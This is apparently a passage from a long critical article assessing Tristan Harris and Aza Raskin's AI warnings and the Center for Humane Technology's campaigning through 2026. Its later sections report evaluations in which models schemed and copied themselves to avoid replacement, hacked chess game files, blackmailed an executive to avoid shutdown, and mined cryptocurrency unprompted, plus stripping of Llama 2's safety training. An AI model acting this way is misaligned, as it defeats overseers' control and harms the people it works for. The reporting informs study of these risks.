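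A less striking version of the slide's claim is accurate, and it is still alarming. In 2022, nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who responded to the survey gave at least a 10 percent chance that human-level AI, if built, would turn out extremely badly in the long run, with human extinction as the example. Raskin had it almost right in March 2023. In the NBC interview transcribed in *Video Link*, Lester Holt credits him with the finding that "nearly half" of researchers saw such a chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction".

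### Chemistry, theory of mind and sudden abilities

Most of the talk's technical examples were days or weeks old when Harris and Raskin presented them, and few had received any scrutiny. The pair said, for example, that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", that ChatGPT was better at it than many systems built for the purpose, and that OpenAI had therefore given 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies.

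Within days of the podcast's release, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut made a very similar claim, tweeting that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry", that nobody had programmed it to, and that it "decided to teach itself". He did not name his source, but judging by the wording, it was probably the talk. Mitchell replied that every sentence was incorrect, and other researchers, including the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, also objected. She explains in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that nothing inside the chatbot decides anything, and that its training text contained plenty of chemistry. Murphy answered that he had been using shorthand and accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers away from regulation. Mitchell found the accusation strange, since she and many of the other critics wanted the transparency rules he was arguing for.

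The researchers were right about the mechanism. Harris had told his audience that he was not describing systems with minds or goals of their own, but it was natural to read "taught themselves" as Murphy did. It is still true, more narrowly, that OpenAI had not set out to build a chemistry tool and did not know in advance how much chemistry its model could do. In *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, Jablonka and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 could match or beat specialised models on some problems, particularly where data were scarce. But they had first trained it further on chemistry examples, which is quite different from a model silently teaching itself.

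The nerve gas claim had much less evidence to support it. Harris and Raskin described no test in which the chatbot had helped anyone make a weapon. The nearest published experiment was about biology. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) found that teams with access to the language models of 2023 produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. The danger Harris and Raskin described became more plausible later. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. But the claim was unsupported as a statement about the ChatGPT of March 2023.

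Harris and Raskin's claim about theory of mind evidently came from Kosinski (2023), *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which had appeared the month before their talk. Kosinski gave models stories in which a character holds a false belief, such as when someone moves an object while the character is away. A GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70 percent of these tasks, about as many as a seven-year-old, and one from November 2022 solved 93 percent, like a nine-year-old. Harris and Raskin repeated those ages and presented them as a trend of two years of development in 11 months.

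Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed within weeks how fragile this performance was. In one standard story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what a character who reads the label will think is inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

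Kosinski used a stricter test in the version of his paper published in 2024, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. A model had to solve eight variants of a story, including ones where the character's belief was true, before the task counted as solved. The November 2022 model's score fell from 93 percent to 20 percent, but GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat adults at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests but did worse at spotting a faux pas. Harris and Raskin had therefore overstated what the models of 2022 could do, but were broadly right that the ability was growing quickly.

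Raskin presented the sudden abilities of larger language models as something no one could predict or explain. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) had collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones abruptly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to earn any credit, and gets each digit right with probability *p*. Its score is then *p*⁵, which jumps from 3 to 59 percent as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With partial credit for each digit, the score would rise steadily from 50 to 90 percent.

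This explains a lot, but not everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stay at chance until their general skill at predicting text passes a threshold, even with smoother scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave smaller models extra training on a task and could sometimes forecast such a jump in models trained with up to about four times as much computing power. The claim that "no one can actually predict when that'll happen" was therefore too strong. A user who needs the whole sum to be right still experiences a jump, even if the underlying improvement is gradual, so the talk's advice to test models before releasing them holds up better than its explanation of why.

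A smaller claim, that there was "no research" on making models behave as intended in the longer term, was false. *AI safety via debate*, published by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, proposed a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

### The forecasts

Raskin said that 2023 was the year in which "all content-based verification breaks", meaning that people could no longer trust a voice, a face or a document on its own. The forecast was **wrong** as he stated it, because not all such verification broke that year, but its direction was right. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of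 the time. Yet some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity after cloning had made it insecure, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told bankers in July 2025 that this alarmed him.

Raskin's remark about "the last human election" meant that he expected computing power to decide elections after 2024. The first American presidential election after that is in 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecast. It may be hard to judge even then, because the richer campaign can usually buy more of everything, not just computing power.

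There was little sign that AI took over the 2024 campaign. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half the cases, and argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. One experiment gives Raskin's claim some support. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris with likely Trump voters two months before the vote. It moved them about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect researchers had measured for campaign advertisements in earlier elections. However, the participants had volunteered for the conversation, and a campaign would need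 to get its opponent's supporters to agree to one.

Raskin's forecast of a superhuman AlphaPersuade is largely **borne out**. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But the talk's political scenario depended on bots that befriend voters and work on them for years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a mild form of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The study lasted eight weeks rather than six years and covered one policy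 rather than party allegiance, but so far open argument looks much more powerful than hidden persuasion.

The related claim about a "race to intimacy" has proved **at least partly right**. Several companies sell chatbots as companions, and families have sued over the harm they say these chatbots did to their children. It is unclear whether intimacy decides which company wins, as Raskin predicted, since most people seem to choose a chatbot for work and information.

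Automated exploitation of code is the clearest success. Raskin's 2023 demonstration used one piece of pasted code and needed a human to direct each step. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, with a few successful intrusions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The result therefore does not show that any company could be compromised as easily, but the forecast is still **borne out** by a wide margin.

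Raskin also predicted that AI would reach expert level on competition mathematics in 2023, probably with a score of 100 percent. That August, Zhou and colleagues reported 84 percent on the relevant benchmark, using GPT-4 with a tool for running code. This was above the 80 percent mark he had shown his audience, so the forecast was **borne out** except for the perfect score. His claim that "AI makes stronger AI" has also become literally true. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding system built on Gemini models, found a change that cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The "double exponential" that he said would follow is **too vague to judge**, because he never said what quantity would grow that way.

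Harris argued that slower public releases in America would also slow Chinese progress, and in May 2023 the Center for Humane Technology added that the West's race was helping China catch up. American companies did not slow down, so the forecast was never tested, and without a stated size or date it is **too vague to judge**. In support of it, Harris had said that the Chinese government did not trust large language models enough to let its population use them, but by the end of August 2023 Baidu had opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public with official approval.

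Another supporting point has turned out stronger than it looked. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, a chatbot can help a competitor even when its files never leave the company. But Chinese developers no longer depend on leaked American models. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led one independent index of models that anyone can download. The best Chinese models remain some months behind the best American ones. Fewer American releases might have widened that gap, or might only have pushed Chinese companies to do more of the work themselves sooner.

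## Campaigning on AI from the 2023 Senate forum to 2026

On 13 September 2023, six months after the San Francisco talk, Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums". Harris and Raskin were both invited to speak, according to CHT's podcast, Your Undivided Attention. Press Herald reported that more than two-thirds of senators attended, along with over 20 executives, union leaders and advocates, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

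In March, Harris and Raskin had asked for a televised meeting much like the Senate forum. Schumer closed most of the forum to the press, and senators could not ask questions during the morning session, which annoyed Elizabeth Warren.

### The Llama 2 exchange

Harris used the forum to criticise Llama 2, a language model that Meta let anyone download. He said his team had cheaply removed its safety controls, and that the model had then given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Harris disagreed, saying the model offered more detail and guidance than a search would.

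People in the room remembered the exchange differently. One senator called it one of the few moments that caught people's attention, though the discussion moved straight to the next speaker. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, which relays a later Politico report, describes laughter at Zuckerberg's reply and quotes an official who said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be".

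The answers were dangerous only if they were accurate and hard to find elsewhere. Outside experts could check neither point, because the answers stayed private. But Zuckerberg was probably right about how little help Llama 2 offered. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told senators that July that the models of the time could supply only some of the steps towards such a weapon, and not reliably, and Anthropic's models were stronger than Llama 2. The experiment by Mouton and colleagues also supports Zuckerberg's view.

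Harris's claim about the safety controls was better supported. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published similar evidence about Llama 2 within weeks. Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, listed Meta's safeguards as careful choice of training data, adversarial testing, further training to make the model safer, and filters added by cloud companies. Someone who downloads the model can undo the further training and avoid the filters. After that, only the choice of training data still offers protection, and Meta cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

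Zuckerberg argued that open release let more people find and fix faults, spread the benefits to smaller businesses, and kept the world's technical standard American at a time when the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also said Meta would reconsider if its systems approached superintelligence, and in July 2025 he wrote that it would need to be careful about what it released openly. Harris objected to leaving that judgement to Meta, which he said had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'"

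When Schumer asked the Senate forum whether government should intervene in AI, everyone raised a hand, which encouraged Harris. He told Fox Business that unless something restrained the race between companies, "it will end in tragedy". Asked whether AI threatened humanity, he said "Yes", whereas in March he had mostly cited other people's estimates of the risk of extinction.

Despite the show of hands, participants disagreed about what the government should regulate. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, tried to move the discussion from machines that work too well to those that don't work well enough. She pointed out that GPT-4's good results on a medical school admission test did not make it fit for use in medicine. Schumer devoted a later forum to "doomsday scenarios" and opened it by asking each of the 17 participants how likely they thought doom was. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*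 (Miller, 2023) lists neither Harris nor Raskin as attending. The forums ended that December, and the hosts handed the work to Senate committees. In May 2024 Schumer's group recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research but left those committees to draft any new rules.

### Making companies pay for harm

CHT put much of its effort into liability, which Raskin had mentioned only briefly in the talk. It wants the law to treat AI systems as products, whose makers can owe damages for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless. CHT also wants AI companies to owe a duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

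The proposal follows from the race argument. Suppose a company gains $50 million by releasing a chatbot now instead of testing it for another six months, but releasing early carries a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the gain. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, its expected payment is $10 million and it releases the chatbot, whereas it would wait if it expected to pay for all of the harm. Its rivals face the same rule, so it no longer loses the market to them by being careful.

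Liability works best when a product injures an identifiable person whose family can sue. It works much less well for the other harms Harris and Raskin describe. Nobody can easily sue over a more polarised country. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Liability offers even less protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a case.

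CHT replies to opponents of early regulation, such as Grady and Castro, that drug and car makers already live with such rules. Harris made much the same argument in 2023. It fairly answers the claim that liability is incompatible with innovation. But courts may find it harder to say what counts as a defect in a chatbot, because it produces a different conversation for every user, whereas a faulty brake fails in roughly the same way in every car.

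### Garcia, Raine and the lawsuits that followed

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia, and CHT gave her lawyers technical advice.

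Garcia's lawyers argued that the app was a defective product because the company had designed it to seem human and encourage emotional dependence, without adequate protection or warnings for children. Raskin had made a similar point in 2023, when he predicted that companies would compete for intimacy. Character Technologies replied that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce, because users have a right to receive speech.

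In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product liability claims where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Character Technologies stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges do not have to follow it.

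CHT also advised the lawyers in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Their complaint includes claims of product liability, negligence and wrongful death. It also makes the race argument directly, alleging that OpenAI cut safety testing of its GPT-4o model to about a week so it could launch before a Google event.

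OpenAI responded in November 2025 that it had not caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the product and broken its terms of use. OpenAI had introduced parental controls by then. Causation is likely to be a hard question in such cases, because a jury must separate a chatbot's effect from everything else in a troubled person's life.

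*The AI Roadmap*, the Center for Humane Technology's 2026 policy programme, says that companies are trying to avoid accountability by claiming that chatbot output is protected speech, "or even that AI products deserve legal personhood". The first claim matches Character Technologies' defence in the Florida case, but the second does not, because the company relied on the rights of its human users.

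Legislators have moved more slowly. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which takes the approach CHT favours. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue over defective ones. A year later, FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) described AI regulation as still under debate in Congress, where a dispute over data centres had recently overshadowed it. California went further in October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires safeguards on companion chatbots and lets injured users sue, though he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

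The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 and five private complaints around the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), which had represented Garcia and the Raines under a slightly longer name, filed three complaints that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

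CHT can reasonably claim to have helped with two early cases that other lawyers have since built on, but it is much harder to credit CHT with the wave of lawsuits that followed. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the states' August settlement with Meta encouraged them to bring more cases, and they note that many of the accusations against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. The eight state complaints also share the same counsel and long identical passages.

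According to Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan, Raskin testified in a case that accused Meta of knowingly using addictive technologies to steer children towards harmful content. He had designed infinite scroll, so he knew such techniques first-hand. A New Mexico jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The jury heard a great deal of other evidence, including Meta's internal documents, so the verdict doesn't show how much influence Raskin had.

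### The 2025 TED talk

In April 2025 Harris gave a TED talk called "Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation", about a choice between two bad outcomes. The first, which he called chaos, would come from letting everyone have powerful AI. This would help businesses and scientists, but also people who want to make deepfakes, break into computers or build biological weapons. The second, which he called dystopia, would come from restricting AI to a few trusted companies or governments. They would gain unprecedented wealth and power, and Harris asked whom the audience would trust with it. He wanted a "narrow path" between the two, on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

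This argument is more careful than the one Harris had made about Llama 2. At the Senate forum he had concentrated on the danger of letting everyone have a model, and the obvious remedy, keeping it inside Meta, would have strengthened one of the world's most powerful companies. He acknowledged that drawback in the TED talk. But "matching responsibility" is a standard for judging solutions, and it leaves open who should enforce it. An authority strong enough to keep dangerous models away from everyone else would be the sort of concentrated power that Harris fears.

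In 2023 Harris and Raskin had talked mainly about abilities that surprised developers. Harris now said that models lied and schemed when they learned they were about to be retrained or replaced, and that they cheated at games they were losing. These claims correspond to published tests. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, gave models a goal and let them find documents saying they would be replaced. In a minority of runs, some models tried to copy themselves to another server, and some later denied it. Palisade Research found that certain models, when losing to a strong chess program, altered the game's files.

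Harris later added a blackmail experiment to his warnings. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company and gave them information showing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The Singju Post (2025) lists AI blackmail among the topics of Harris's November 2025 interview on the podcast Diary of a CEO, and StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026) lists blackmail, self-replication and cryptocurrency mining in its summary of an April 2026 interview.

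Most of these experiments show what a model can do in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the model few ways to reach its goal other than blackmail, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. The cryptocurrency example is more troubling because researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had started mining during training without anyone asking it to. Harris is right that companies have trained systems whose behaviour they do not fully control. The experiments don't establish how often such behaviour would occur outside a laboratory, or that it would lead to a takeover.

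In March 2023, Harris and Raskin set aside the "AGI apocalypse" to focus on what chatbots would do to society. By 2025, Harris's case centred on deceptive and uncontrolled AI and the concentration of power.

In the 2023 talk, he asked only for slower public deployment. By 2026, according to StationLM's summary, he wanted action before AI could improve itself to the point where control became impossible, which means slowing development inside the companies.

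He also looked to different people to act. The 2023 talk had relied heavily on companies negotiating with one another, but in the TED talk Harris called for product liability, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI companions for children, which legislators would have to enact. By November 2025 he was urging ordinary citizens to protest, in an interview that, according to The Singju Post, treated the next two years as critical. As evidence that people can coordinate, he cited the treaties on nuclear testing and the ozone layer, which are encouraging precedents but dealt with easier problems. Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, while governments have no equally simple way to detect what a data centre is training. Manufacturers also had affordable substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

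### *The AI Doc*, the Roadmap and the Human Movement

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary featuring Harris and Raskin, reached American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) describes interviews with leading AI executives, researchers and critics "who all voice similar concerns". The film interviews a broader range of people than *The Social Dilemma*, which relied mostly on former insiders. Its director, Daniel Roher, began the project when he was about to become a father and wondered what world his children would inherit.

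It is unclear how far to believe the executives, because a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, as Sifry had suggested in 2023. In September 2026, the hosts of TMZ Live asked Harris why the public shouldn't be cynical about chief executives who had suddenly begun warning about AI. He answered that new tests had frightened them and their scientists. Miller's account of the Senate's "doomsday" forum in 2023 gives Harris some support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell noticed there that the people who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. At least in that room, commercial interest seemed to encourage people to play the danger down.

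CHT used the film to send viewers to a political programme. Center for Humane Technology's *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* (2026), released on 2 April, introduced a report with seven principles, each with proposals for laws, product design and social norms:

- AI should be built safely and transparently.
- AI companies owe a duty of care to the public.
- AI design should center human well-being.
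- AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
- AI innovation should not come at the expense of people's rights and freedom.
- AI should have internationally agreed limits.
- AI power should be balanced in society.

The programme is much wider than the requests of March 2023, which barely touched on jobs, personal data or the wealth of AI companies. It also still draws heavily on CHT's critique of social media. The organisation argues that companies make chatbots seem human because emotionally dependent users keep chatting, which gives the companies more data and a stronger product. In this account, companies measure a chatbot's success by the time users spend on it, as they did with the news feed.

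Some of the principles conflict. Independent oversight and rigorous testing cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones, which makes it harder to balance power. Zuckerberg's answer to concentrated power was to give models away. CHT replies in the Roadmap that power has kept concentrating even as open release has spread the technology. That may be true, but it does not show that power would be less concentrated if companies released fewer models openly.

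CHT is also not fully consistent on human-like design. In the Roadmap, it asks for special protections for children. But in the short version on its *The AI Doc* page, it says flatly that AI "must not be designed to mimic humanity", which, read literally, would rule out most of the chatbots that adults use.

The same page invites viewers to join the Human Movement, which CHT calls "how ordinary people get a seat at the table". This is an aspiration, and neither the number of allied groups nor the size of the film's audience shows that it has been achieved. But the alliances are unusually broad. CHT's partners for the film include the Center for AI Safety, the children's campaigners Fairplay and a group of engaged Buddhists. Another partner is Palisade Research, which ran the chess experiment Harris cites, so some of his evidence comes from an ally. CHT also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*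 (2026), published in March, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The range of signatories confirms that worry about AI crosses the usual political lines, though CHT was only one of many.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. Harris soon gave interviews about it. According to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Warns Humanity Is Halfway to Full Takeover* (2026), he described roughly 1,200 AI agents that had organised themselves and created a secret language. The article never quotes him using the headline's phrase about a takeover. Asked whether AI could get into America's nuclear systems, he called it a real concern and pointed to war games in which models repeatedly chose to launch nuclear weapons.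 Those games are a good reason to keep AI away from launch decisions, but they don't show whether AI could break into the systems.

Tristan Harris's recorded words on takeover are shorter and less precise than the headlines. In an April interview on Sam Harris's podcast, according to StationLM's *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, he said, "In the race between the US and China, AI will win." He also quoted Raskin's remark that "this is essentially the last mistake we ever get to make". These statements express a conviction that a race without limits ends in loss of control, but neither man attached a probability or a date to them, so nobody can test them as forecasts.

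In October, Harris answered people who think America and China will never agree by telling Democracy Now! that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" becomes greater than "the fear of me losing to you". If everyone comes to believe that racing leads to a shared disaster, each would prefer to stop, provided the others stop too. An agreement would then be possible but not easy, because a government that doubts its rival will keep the bargain, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, still has a reason to race. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), Harris said that other countries could force the two powers to act, and that pressure from the public and Congress could bring the companies together.

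Members of the Trump administration responded to the new warnings by questioning their timing, less than two months before the midterm elections. Bernie Sanders urged Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on a ban on superintelligence. He also introduced a bill to ban it in the United States, but the bill has not become law.

After calling for a collective effort to reduce the pace, Amodei announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which fits Harris's account of the race. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and there is no sign that Harris's campaign caused it.
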